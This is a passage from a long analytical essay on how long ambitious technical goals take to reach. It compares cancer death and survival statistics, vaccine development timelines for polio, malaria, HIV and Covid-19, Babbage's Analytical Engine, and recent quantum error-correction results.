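Five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. If a man's cancer causes symptoms at 67 and kills him at 70, he counts as a death within five years. Had a scan found the same cancer at 64, he would have counted as a survivor even if he still died at 70. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. If 50 of 100 patients survive and doctors then diagnose 50 more people with harmless tumours, survival rises from 50 to 67 percent, though the same 50 people die. Five-year survival for prostate cancer rose from 68 percent in the mid-1970s to 97 percent in the mid-1990s, and much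 of that gain came from blood tests that found many more early cancers.

Survival rates can also hide progress. The survival rate for cervical cancer was 69 percent in the mid-1970s and is 68 percent now, but the death rate has fallen by more than half. Screening lets doctors remove abnormal tissue before it becomes cancer, and women who never get the disease do not appear in survival statistics.

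Still, part of the overall gain is real. Five-year survival for cancers that had already spread to distant organs rose from 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent in 2015–2021. Better scans may explain some of this, because they reveal small distant tumors in patients whom doctors would once have put in an earlier stage. But scans can't explain the drop in the death rate from melanoma, a skin cancer. That rate had been flat for two decades, then fell by nearly 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2017 as new drugs arrived, even though more people were getting the disease.

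### Smoking, screening and treatment

Goddard, Feuer and colleagues modeled five cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate) to estimate how many deaths prevention, screening and treatment had each averted, in *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening, and treatment efforts, 1975-2020* (2024). HealthDay's *Screening Primary Driver of Averted Cancer Deaths From 1975 to 2020* (2024) gives their total as 5.94 million deaths averted, with 4.75 million (80 percent) due to prevention and screening and the other 20 percent due to treatment.

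Much of this came from a decline in smoking, despite HealthDay's headline. Goddard and colleagues attribute 98 percent of the averted lung cancer deaths to people smoking less. Screening accounts for 56 percent of the averted prostate cancer deaths. The death rate from breast cancer also fell, by 44 percent between 1989 and 2023, but Siegel and colleagues cite a study that credits treatment with three-quarters of that improvement.

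The 20 percent probably understates what treatment has achieved against cancer as a whole, because the five cancers do not include leukaemia, lymphoma, melanoma or testicular cancer, where drugs have made the most difference. But the broad result still makes the War on Cancer hard to use as a record of technological progress. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. This decline saved more lives than any drug, and scientists already knew that smoking caused lung cancer before Lasker placed her advertisement.

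### The argument over whether the war was being lost

*Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. Diagnosing more people does little to distort it, and using it stops anyone from picking out only the cancers with improving results. The rate had risen by 8.7 percent between 1962 and 1982. Bailar and Smith wrote, "We are losing the war against cancer." They called 35 years of work focused mainly on treatment a "qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

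Colleagues had told Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, since smoking was driving the increase. Without lung cancer, the cancer death rate since 1950 fell by 13 percent instead of rising by 8. They replied that deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had also changed for reasons that had little to do with treatment. When they removed those as well, the rate had barely changed in thirty years.

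The critics had several good replies. Some wrote to the journal that many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, too early to benefit from the new programme. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, pointed out that doctors did not widely use chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery until the 1980s. Another correspondent split the figures by age and found that death rates had dropped substantially in every group under 50. Peter Greenwald, who ran cancer prevention at the NCI, objected to judging research, prevention, screening and treatment by one statistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*.

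One critic, the Chicago oncologist Jacob Bitran, saw nothing to suggest that half-hearted campaigns against smoking would reduce lung cancer, and called attempts to educate the public fruitless. Bailar and Smith correctly thought the campaigns were already working.

In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found that the cancer death rate had peaked in 1991 and fallen by 1 percent by 1994, when it was still 6 percent higher than in 1970. They saw little reason to change the 1986 verdict, although they acknowledged large gains for children and young adults. They predicted that the decline would continue, mainly because people were smoking less, but were sceptical of the new treatments expected from molecular biology. Bailar suggested giving two-thirds of the NCI's budget to prevention, though he called that share a "rubber number" when The Cancer Letter, a newsletter, asked how he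 had arrived at it.

Later data partly support both sides. The cancer death rate stopped rising five years after Bailar and Smith wrote that the war was being lost, and has since fallen for more than three decades. Greenspan was right that better breast cancer treatment had not yet shown up in the figures. Drugs such as imatinib show that Bailar and Gornik were too pessimistic about molecular biology, but they were right that prevention would save the most lives.

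In the mid-1980s the NCI set a goal of halving the age-adjusted cancer death rate by 2000. Bailar and Smith predicted that it would miss the goal, and it did, by a wide margin. Even by 2023, the rate had fallen only about a third from its 1986 level. If it keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year, as it has since 2001, it will reach half its 1986 level in the early 2040s.

### How to count the case

It is simplest to treat the War on Cancer as an open goal. The advertisement's sponsors wanted cancer to become almost nonexistent, which is a clearer target than people usually recognize. That target remains unmet 57 years after they set it and 50 years after their deadline.

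A second approach is to count each cancer separately, which gives credit for the goals that doctors have reached. This risks survivorship bias, because people remember testicular cancer and forget pancreatic cancer, for which five-year survival has risen only from 3 to 13 percent. It is fairer to apply one test to a complete list. Of the 23 broad kinds of cancer for which Siegel and colleagues give survival rates, only thyroid cancer had a five-year rate of at least 90 percent in the mid-1970s. Four of the other 22 have since passed that mark: breast, prostate and testicular cancer, and melanoma. Earlier detection helped raise the rates for at least three of these. On the other hand, the count misses the successes with childhood and chronic myeloid leukaemia because it groups all leukaemias together.

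For a base rate, it is better to enter the advertisement's goal as still open after 57 years than to leave the case out as badly posed. Leaving out the Act's goal is reasonable, because almost any progress would "advance the national effort against cancer" and nobody could say when the effort had succeeded. But a sample without diffuse goals would contain too many goals that, like the moon landing, looked achievable from the start. The individual cancers are better kept in a separate sample, so that one campaign does not count 23 times.

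## Vaccines against polio, malaria and HIV

A vaccine usually has one target, whereas "cancer" covers hundreds of diseases. Vaccines expose the immune system to a harmless form or fragment of a germ, so that the body can respond quickly if the real germ arrives. Polio, malaria and HIV can be compared because scientists wanted the same kind of product for each. A polio vaccine took 47 years from the discovery of the virus. A malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization (WHO) would recommend for wide use took 141 years from the discovery of the parasite, and it prevents only some cases. Scientists identified HIV 43 years ago and still have no vaccine for it.

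All three figures start from the identification of the germ, which is the technical opening for a vaccine.

### Polio and the problem of growing the virus

In Vienna in 1908, Karl Landsteiner and Erwin Popper injected monkeys with spinal cord tissue from a boy who had died of polio. The monkeys fell ill. Landsteiner and Popper could find no bacteria in the tissue, so they concluded that a virus was responsible. In 1911 Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute in New York, told reporters that a cure was not far off.

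For the next four decades, the main source of the virus was the nervous tissue of infected monkeys. This tissue was expensive, and injecting it was dangerous because it can provoke the immune system into attacking the brain. In 1935 two American researchers tested vaccines made from it anyway. Maurice Brodie used formaldehyde to kill the virus in ground-up monkey spinal cord, while John Kolmer used live virus that he had tried to weaken with chemicals. They injected thousands of children. About a dozen developed polio soon afterwards and roughly half of them died, most likely because of Kolmer's vaccine. Nobody tested another polio vaccine on people until 1950.

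A misleading experiment added to the delay. In 1936 Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky reported that they could grow poliovirus only in nerve tissue, but their strain had adapted to nerve cells after passing through many monkey brains. In 1949 John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins grew a different strain in human skin and muscle cells. They also had antibiotics to keep bacteria out of their cultures, but the 1936 experiment might have worked with a better strain.

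The remaining steps toward a vaccine had depended on this one. Laboratories could now produce large amounts of virus without nerve tissue and test for it by watching whether cells died rather than by infecting monkeys. This advance came 41 years after Landsteiner and Popper's experiment, and the vaccine followed six years later.

Jonas Salk's vaccine used virus killed with formaldehyde, as Brodie's had. The 1954 field trial involved 1.8 million children because polio was so rare that a small trial would have recorded hardly any cases. In some areas, doctors offered the vaccine to second-graders and compared them with first- and third-graders. In others, they gave about 400,000 children either the vaccine or a dummy injection at random, without knowing which one each child received. Polio occurred in 28 per 100,000 children given the vaccine and 71 per 100,000 given the dummy, a reduction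 of about 60 percent. The vaccine reduced paralytic cases by more, about 70 percent.

Random assignment mattered because children whose parents refused to take part were already at lower risk of polio. They had 46 cases per 100,000, fewer than the placebo group. They tended to come from poorer families and were more likely to have become immune through a mild infection in infancy. Comparing vaccinated volunteers with everyone else therefore made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

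The US government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day the trial results came out. Cutter Laboratories, one of the manufacturers, soon sold batches that contained live virus. They infected about 200,000 people, of whom 200 were left severely paralysed and 10 died, according to Pink Sheet's *What Came Before COVID-19*. This disaster was much bigger than the one in 1935, but it did not stop the programme. The trial had given doctors good evidence that a properly made vaccine worked, so they could treat the deaths as a manufacturing failure.

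### Malaria and partial success

The French army doctor Alphonse Laveran saw the malaria parasite in a soldier's blood in Algeria in 1880. The parasite has about 5,000 genes. It changes form as it moves from the mosquito to the human liver and then to the blood, so antibodies that recognise one form may do nothing against the next.

The first good evidence that a malaria vaccine was possible came in 1967, when Ruth Nussenzweig and her colleagues in New York protected mice from infection by giving them irradiated sporozoites, the form of the parasite that mosquitoes inject. The radiation left the sporozoites unable to cause disease. In the early 1970s, other researchers protected a few human volunteers with bites from irradiated mosquitoes. But full protection could take a thousand bites, and nobody could produce sporozoites without mosquitoes.

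In the 1980s the company now called GSK and the US Army began work on RTS,S, a malaria vaccine made from part of a protein on the sporozoite's surface. Its main trial, which ran from 2009 to 2014, enrolled 15,459 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among children first vaccinated at 5 to 17 months, the vaccine prevented about half of malaria cases in the first year. Over about four years it prevented 36 percent with a fourth dose and 28 percent without one. It worked less well in younger infants. The WHO recommended RTS,S in October 2021, after pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, and recommended a cheaper vaccine, R21, in October 2023. R21 prevented 75 percent of cases over a year where children received it just before the malaria season, and 68 percent where malaria spread all year.

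In 2006 the WHO and its partners set a target of having, by 2025, a vaccine that prevented more than 80 percent of malaria cases for more than four years. Neither vaccine comes close on duration, so by that standard the goal is still unmet after 146 years. RTS,S does meet the lower standard of being worth giving to children, since deaths among eligible children fell by 13 percent during the pilots. For a base rate, it seems reasonable to count the malaria goal as reached in 2021, as long as nobody treats the malaria vaccine as equal to the polio vaccine.

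### Two forecasts and five trials for HIV

French scientists identified HIV in 1983. On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that an American team had found the cause of AIDS. According to the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, she also hoped scientists could produce a vaccine within two years. An official briefing paper from the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), made a narrower forecast: "Within two years, a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing." American researchers began testing a candidate in people in 1987, only about a year later than forecast. The forecast was a fair estimate of how soon a candidate could be made, but it didn't cover whether the candidate would work.

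The second forecast was more ambitious. In a commencement address, *Ethical principals must guide technology*, Clinton (1997) recalled Kennedy's moon goal and asked Americans to commit themselves to "developing an AIDS vaccine within the next decade", which meant by May 2007. Kennedy's advisers had told him that a landing was feasible. But the head of the US AIDS vaccine effort thought Clinton's timetable optimistic, according to *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997), which names a lack of scientific knowledge as the obstacle.

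Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* summarises the main trials since then:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, stopped in 2007 | 3,000 | No protection, and a higher risk for some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand, reported in 2009 | 16,402 | 31 percent fewer infections over three and a half years |
| HVTN 702, South Africa, stopped in 2020 | 5,404 | No protection |
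| Imbokodo, southern Africa, stopped in 2021 | 2,600 | Too little protection to continue |
| Mosaico, Europe and the Americas, stopped in 2023 | 3,900 | No protection |

RV144 is the only HIV vaccine trial to have shown protection, and its result is fragile. The vaccine group had 51 infections and the placebo group had 74, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included seven people who had been infected before their first injection. HVTN 702 then tested a redesigned version of the vaccine and found no protection.

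The malaria vaccine RTS,S won approval with a long-term efficacy of 36 percent, only slightly higher than the 31 percent found in RV144, the HIV vaccine trial in Thailand. But young children in parts of Africa catch malaria so often that a vaccine preventing a third of cases can prevent more than one case per child. HIV was much rarer in Thailand, and vaccinating 8,000 people there prevented about 23 infections at best.

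### Natural immunity as a guide

Most people who catch polio recover without paralysis and are then immune to that type of the virus, so a polio vaccine only has to imitate the infection. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* recounts that Edward Jenner used the same principle against smallpox in 1796, when he noticed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox.

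Doctors know of only a handful of people who may have cleared HIV without treatment, so vaccine designers have almost no examples of natural recovery to imitate. *Can immunological principles and cross-disciplinary science illuminate the path to vaccines* (Wilson and Karp, 2015) argues that vaccines against HIV and malaria must therefore do something that infection does not.

HIV mutates so fast that one patient soon carries many different strains. The parts of the virus that provoke the strongest immune response also vary most, so antibodies against them work on few other strains, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). But some patients make broadly neutralising antibodies, which attack parts of the virus that hardly change. Wilson and Karp report that these antibodies appear months or years after infection, and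 that fewer than 20 percent of patients make moderately good ones and only 1 or 2 percent make exceptional ones.

HIV inserts its genes into long-lived immune cells, where it can lie dormant out of reach of both antibodies and drugs. Many vaccines allow a brief infection and help the body clear it, but an HIV vaccine has to stop the virus before it establishes this reservoir.

Malaria falls between polio and HIV. People who live for years where malaria is common build up partial immunity, which fades if they move away. The vaccines also give partial protection that fades.

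Natural immunity is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a vaccine is possible. Wilson and Karp list tetanus, diphtheria and human papillomavirus (HPV) among the diseases where vaccines protect better than infection does. Natural immunity is a poor guide to when a vaccine will arrive. The polio vaccine had to wait for Enders's work and arrived in 1955, though natural immunity to polio was just as strong in 1908.

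Difficult vaccines take longer mainly because more candidates fail, rather than because each takes longer to test. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, a cost model, assumes that a simple vaccine candidate needs 9.5 years from laboratory work to the end of its final trial, and an "unprecedented" one 12.5 years. Multiplying the model's success rates for each stage gives the simple candidate about a 9 percent chance of succeeding and the unprecedented one about 0.4 percent. At those rates, developers would need about 11 simple candidates for each success, but more than 240 unprecedented ones.

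### HIV prevention in late 2026

Many HIV vaccine researchers now work on germline targeting. Antibodies come from B cells, and only a few of the B cells that have not yet encountered an antigen could eventually produce broadly neutralising antibodies. The first injection contains an engineered protein that activates those few cells, and later injections use different proteins to guide their descendants towards making these antibodies.

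A 2026 study in *Nature* tried this in macaques. About 44 percent of the animals made broadly neutralising antibodies, according to Free Press Journal's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*, but the Hindustan Times reports that only one reached a level the researchers considered protective. Shane Crotty, who co-led the work, compared it to the Apollo programme, which took eight years to reach the moon. The HIV collaboration took 14 years to get this result.

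Nobody has yet tested germline targeting in a large human trial. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial of any HIV vaccine to be five or more years away. If that trial took as long as RV144, which ran for about six years, its result would come in about 2037 at the earliest, 54 years after the goal was set.

Funding has become less reliable too. The South African trial BRILLIANT 011 was due to start in 2025, but the United States cut off much of its international research funding. The researchers found other money and began a smaller version, planned for 20 participants, in January 2026 (Daily Maverick, *The amazing people driving a ‘truly South African’ HIV vaccine study*, 2026).

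Gilead's drug lenacapavir has achieved much of what people wanted from an HIV vaccine. It binds to the protein shell around the virus's genes and disrupts several stages of its life cycle. People who don't have HIV can take it as an injection twice a year to prevent infection. In a trial among women and girls in South Africa and Uganda, nobody who received it caught HIV. After the researchers offered it to everyone in the trial, none of the nearly 4,200 women caught HIV over the following year, according to NPR's *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV* (2026).

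US regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, at an expected price of $40 a year (Ungar, *A Generic HIV Prevention Drug Arrives in Zambia*, 2026). By that month, more than 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose of Gilead's version (HealthStat.gr, *HIV*, 2026).

Lenacapavir does not train the immune system, so its protection wears off when the injections stop. Vaccine researchers hope for a vaccine that a child could receive in the first year of life and never need again, according to the Sunday Times article *SA launches first human HIV vaccine trial* (2026). Heckler and Clinton also asked for a vaccine, so the goal as they worded it has not been met. But if the goal was an injection that prevents infection, scientists reached it in 2025, after 42 years. It is similarly hard to decide what counts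 as reaching the goal in fusion, because lasers achieved the gain that Thomson and Blackman had hoped to get from a magnetic machine.

The substitute may also delay the vaccine. Gray points out that effective prevention makes it harder to design an ethical vaccine trial. Researchers can hardly withhold a drug that works, but if every participant takes it, there will be too few infections to show whether the vaccine works.

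### Covid-19 in less than a year

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech less than eleven months later, on 2 December. Much of the work behind it was older. Research on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, had identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the right target and shown how to keep it in a stable shape. The vaccine delivered genetic instructions for making the spike, a technique for which scientists had done much of the groundwork in the 1990s and 2000s, according to the Vaccine Knowledge Project's *History of vaccines*.

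Government money and the pandemic itself also sped up development. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, much as the Manhattan Project had built factories for several routes to a bomb at once. The virus was spreading so quickly that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded the 170 cases it needed in under four months.

In 2019, progress towards a coronavirus vaccine for people would have looked slow. Scientists had identified the SARS virus in 2003, but *A Snapshot of the Global Race for Vaccines Targeting SARS-CoV-2* notes that interest in vaccines faded along with the SARS and MERS outbreaks. Counting from 2003, the first successful vaccine took 17 years.

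### Why published durations disagree

AVAC's *Time to Develop a Vaccine* (2022), a chart from an HIV prevention group, lists the time from finding the cause of a disease to having a vaccine. HIV is brought up to December 2026 here:

| Disease | Cause found | Vaccine | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoid | 1884 | 1989 | 105 |
| Polio | 1908 | 1955 | 47 |
| Whooping cough | 1906 | 1948 | 42 |
| Rotavirus | 1973 | 2006 | 33 |
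| HPV | 1984 | 2006 | 22 |
| Hepatitis B | 1965 | 1981 | 16 |
| Measles | 1953 | 1963 | 10 |
| Covid-19 | 2020 | 2020 | 1 |
| HIV | 1983 | none | more than 43 |

The median is 27.5 years for the eight successes and 33 with HIV included, but several of the dates are open to dispute. Wilson and Karp date the first whooping cough vaccine to 1914, which makes the gap 8 years rather than 42. The British army was using a typhoid vaccine by the end of the 1890s. The measles entry starts at about the time Enders first grew the virus, although experiments had shown in 1911 that a virus causes the disease. Counting from 1911, the stage at which the polio entry starts, would make the measles gap 52 years. The polio gap would be 6 years if it were counted from when that virus was first grown.

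Industry figures for vaccine development time are usually shorter because they count from a later starting point. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) estimated that an average vaccine takes 10.71 years from the preclinical phase, when a developer already has a candidate to test.

Studies of medicine more broadly have the same problem. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) took 32 treatments, each claimed to be effective in a very highly cited paper, and traced them back to their first descriptions. The median gap from first description to highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half ranged from 14 to 44, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. For claims that later studies had not refuted, the median was 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding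 and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three of them arrived at 17 years but measured different parts of the process.

The 24-year figure also has survivorship bias because the sample included only treatments that had become famous. The sample even leaves out many successes. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, points out that the citation rule excluded bone marrow transplants and important antibody drugs for cancer.

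An earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, avoided this bias by starting with 101 very promising laboratory findings from 1979 to 1983 and following them forward. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom did so later. When one finding fails to produce a vaccine, researchers can try another approach, as they did with polio after 1935.

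## The Analytical Engine and the quantum computer

Unlike vaccine researchers, who often had to wait for discoveries in biology, the English mathematician Charles Babbage already had the science he needed. By the end of 1837 he had worked out the main parts of a general-purpose computer, using only arithmetic and clockwork. The first machine that could do the same kind of work ran in 1945. Quantum computers have a similar history so far. Physicists described them in the early 1980s and proved in the 1990s that they could work with imperfect parts, but nobody has built a useful one.

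### Babbage's two machines

In 1822 Babbage proposed his first machine, the Difference Engine, for the narrower purpose of calculating and printing mathematical tables without human error. It worked by repeated addition. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, go up in steps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each step is 2 larger than the one before. A machine can therefore produce the whole table by repeatedly adding 2 to the last step and then adding the new step to the last square.

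The British government began paying for the Difference Engine in 1823 and eventually spent about £17,500, at a time when a steam locomotive cost less than £800. Babbage quarrelled with his engineer, Joseph Clement, about money, and Clement stopped work in 1833 with about half the parts made.

Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine the next year. It had a "store", which held numbers, and a "mill", which did arithmetic on them. Punched cards, an idea he took from the Jacquard silk loom, specified which operation to carry out and which numbers to fetch. The machine could also skip forwards or backwards through the cards depending on a result, such as whether a subtraction had gone below zero. This ability, now called conditional branching, would have let the engine repeat a calculation until the answer was accurate enough, without an operator deciding when to stop.

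In 1834 Babbage told the government that he had thought of a better machine, the Analytical Engine, which made it harder to justify finishing the Difference Engine. Ministers put off a decision for eight years. In November 1842, after the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had called the Difference Engine worthless, Robert Peel's government abandoned it. No government ever paid for the Analytical Engine. Babbage worked on it at his own expense, on and off, until he died in 1871, and built only small trial pieces.

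Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer who had heard Babbage speak in Turin, published the first account of the design in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English in 1843 and added notes much longer than the original. In one note she set out, step by step, how the engine would calculate a series called the Bernoulli numbers. In another she suggested that it could work on things other than numbers, such as musical notes, if someone could express the relations between them as rules.

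### Was the metalworking good enough?

The Science Museum in London tested the common claim that Babbage failed because Victorian workshops could not make parts precisely enough. It built Difference Engine No. 2, a design from the late 1840s that needed about a third as many parts as the first. The museum's engineers used modern tools but held the parts to the precision they had measured in Clement's surviving work, about two thousandths of an inch. They also had to correct a few mistakes in Babbage's drawings. The calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, worked in November 1991, and they finished the printer in 2002.

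Precision was therefore not the obstacle, at least for Difference Engine No. 2. But we can learn little about cost from the test, because modern tools can make thousands of identical parts cheaply, while Clement's men did much of the work by hand. The Analytical Engine was also designed to branch, which Difference Engine No. 2 cannot do. It would have been much larger, and nobody has built it, so it might have jammed in ways that the smaller machine does not.

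The machine built by Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, and his son Edvard is better evidence about cost. They read about the first Difference Engine in a magazine and finished their own working version in 1853, with modest help from the Swedish government. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought it, and the British government ordered a copy, but they sold no others. If so few people wanted a working difference engine, weak demand probably held back the Analytical Engine at least as much as the price of gears did.

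### A century with almost nobody working on it

In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science looked at Babbage's plans, could not estimate what the engine would cost, and advised against building it. His son Henry later built part of the mill, which printed multiples of pi in 1906 but could not be programmed.

Percy Ludgate, a clerk in Dublin, published a design for his own machine in 1909 after working on it, apparently alone, for about six years. Leonardo Torres Quevedo, a Spanish engineer, explained in 1914 how to make an analytical engine from electrical switches and moving parts, and in 1920 he showed a calculator in Paris that took its instructions from a typewriter. Neither man built a full general-purpose machine, and nobody continued either man's work.

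Konrad Zuse, an engineer in Berlin, started work on computers in the mid-1930s without knowing about Babbage. His Z3, demonstrated in May 1941, used more than 2,000 telephone relays and read its program from punched film, but it had no conditional branching. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a machine that did have conditional branching, from 1943. ENIAC ran its first problem in December 1945, using about 18,000 vacuum tubes to do 5,000 additions a second. Reprogramming it meant resetting switches and cables, which could take days. In June 1948 a small machine in Manchester, the "Baby", became the first to run a program from electronic memory.

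ENIAC is the fairest match for Babbage's goal. The Z3 lacked conditional branching, which he had planned. The Manchester Baby went beyond his design by storing its programs in memory, whereas he kept his on punched cards.

| Start | Years to the Z3 (1941) | Years to ENIAC (1945) | Years to the Baby (1948) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1834: Babbage begins the design | 107 | 111 | 114 |
| 1837: he describes it in a manuscript | 104 | 108 | 111 |
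| 1842: Menabrea publishes an account | 99 | 103 | 106 |
| 1935: Zuse begins | 6 | 10 | 13 |

For most of the 108 years between Babbage's manuscript and ENIAC, nobody was trying to build such a machine. A rough count looks like this:

| Period | Who was working on a general-purpose machine | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1837–1846 | Babbage | 9 |
| 1846–1857 | Nobody (Babbage had turned to other things) | 11 |
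| 1857–1871 | Babbage | 14 |
| 1871–1903 | Nobody, apart from Henry Babbage's work on the mill | 32 |
| 1903–1909 | Ludgate | 6 |
| 1909–1914 | Almost nobody | 5 |
| 1914–1920 | Torres Quevedo | 6 |
| 1920–1935 | Almost nobody | 15 |
| 1935–1945 | Zuse, then several funded teams | 10 |

That makes 45 years of effort and 63 idle years. The figure of 45 overstates the effort, because until the late 1930s it was mostly one man working without outside money. The dates for Ludgate and Torres Quevedo are approximate, but moving them by a few years would not change the totals much.

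The wait was partly due to missing technology. ENIAC's designers had vacuum tubes and decades of experience with radio, and a well-funded team in 1840 would have had neither. But telegraph engineers had used relays like Zuse's since the 1840s, and in 1886 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested in a letter that electrical switches could carry out logic. Somebody could probably have built a slow relay computer decades before Zuse did. As with flight, the wait was long mostly because so few people tried.

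### The idea of a quantum computer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Describing a group of qubits takes one number for every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and fifty qubits have about a quadrillion patterns. In a lecture published in 1982, the American physicist Richard Feynman argued that ordinary computers would therefore never simulate quantum systems efficiently, and that physicists should build a computer out of quantum parts instead. The Soviet mathematician Yuri Manin had made a similar point in 1980. Also in 1980, the American physicist Paul Benioff showed that a quantum system could do the work of an ordinary computer.

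In 1985 David Deutsch of Oxford described a universal quantum computer, which could run any quantum program. It had few obvious uses until 1994, when Peter Shor of Bell Laboratories discovered how it could factor large numbers quickly. Much internet encryption relies on such factoring being impractical.

Many physicists doubted that anyone could build a large quantum computer. Even good qubits today make an error about once in every thousand operations, and factoring a number used in encryption would take billions of operations. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, wanted papers on the subject to carry a warning that the scheme would probably not work. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who did some of the leading experiments on single atoms, called a large quantum computer an experimenter's nightmare.

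Shor published the first code for correcting quantum errors in 1995, and by 1998 several groups had proved the threshold theorem. Under this theorem, if each part of the machine fails less often than some fixed threshold, engineers can make a computation of any length as reliable as they like by adding more parts. From then on the quantum computer was mostly engineering-limited (held up because nobody had made known principles work in a device).

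### Why bigger codes make fewer errors

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001 percent. But voting makes the answer worse if each copy is wrong more than 50 percent of the time, which is the threshold for this code.

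Quantum computers cannot copy a qubit or measure it without disturbing it. Instead, they spread one qubit's worth of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and use helper qubits to check small groups of them for consistency. The checks show where something has gone wrong without revealing the information. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, then works out which errors most likely occurred. Because the checks can fail too, the threshold is far lower than for voting, typically 1 percent or less.

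The code distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one valid state into another without any check noticing. A code with an odd distance can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least one more than that to defeat it. This gives an approximate formula for the logical error rate:

logical error rate ∝ (physical error rate ÷ threshold)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Raising the code distance by two adds one to the exponent. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, each step divides the logical error rate by ten. If it is above the threshold, each step increases the logical error rate.

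In 2024 a team at Google showed this in a superconducting chip, where each step cut the errors by a factor of about 2.1. In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported a factor of about 12. They used Helios, a machine with 98 barium ions as qubits, which belongs to the company Quantinuum. They stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks, read it out, and counted how often it had changed:

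| Distance | Physical qubits holding the data | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Each run counts as 20.5 rounds, because preparing the qubit carries about as much risk of error as half a round. For distance 7, three failures in 29,000 runs of 20.5 rounds come to about five per million rounds. The first step cut the error rate by a factor of 14 and the second by about 8. A line fitted through all three points gives a factor of 12 per step.

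The last figure rests on only three failures. Its 68 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9 errors per million, so the second step might have cut errors by a factor of about 4 to 13. Forecasts depend on this factor. If each further step divided the errors by 12, a distance-19 code with 271 data qubits would make about two errors per trillion rounds. A hundred of these codes would need about 27,000 qubits, close to the company's own projection of 30,000, as reported by The Vanguard USA (2026). If each further step divided the errors by only 8, the same code would make about eleven times as many errors.

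The factor of 12 also depends on a decoder that was too slow to use while the machine was running. Two neural networks that were fast enough gave factors of about 7 and 8.

### From storing to computing

The distance-7 test used 73 of Helios's 98 qubits, including helper qubits. The remaining 25 were too few to make a second logical qubit of that quality for the first to interact with.

Lavasani and colleagues tested operations between two logical qubits at the smaller distances. At distance 5 they found about 70 errors per million operations, compared with 950 for unprotected qubits. The Vanguard article, citing *New Scientist*, puts the error rate for operations at roughly ten times that for storage, but this compares operations at distance 5 with storage at distance 7. Storage at distance 5 had 38 errors per million rounds, so the rate for operations was less than twice as high, though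 the tests were not exactly alike.

A month earlier, another Quantinuum team had tried a more compact code that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reports about 280 errors per million logical operations, roughly a quarter of the rate for unprotected qubits.

Both teams tested only Clifford gates, a family of operations that are comparatively easy to protect from errors. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a quantum computer also needs at least one other kind of operation, usually a T gate. Engineers normally supply T gates by preparing "magic states" separately and feeding them into the computation. Lavasani and colleagues say the next task is to show that errors in these states also fall as the code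 grows. Berthusen and colleagues connected their code to a second one that could supply magic states, but did not transfer any between them.

A few teams have demonstrated complete sets of operations, but with many errors or many discarded runs. In *Modular fault-tolerant quantum computing on a non-CSS code* (2026), the average error was 21 percent after the researchers moved a logical state from one logical qubit to another, even though they kept only about one run in 2,900.

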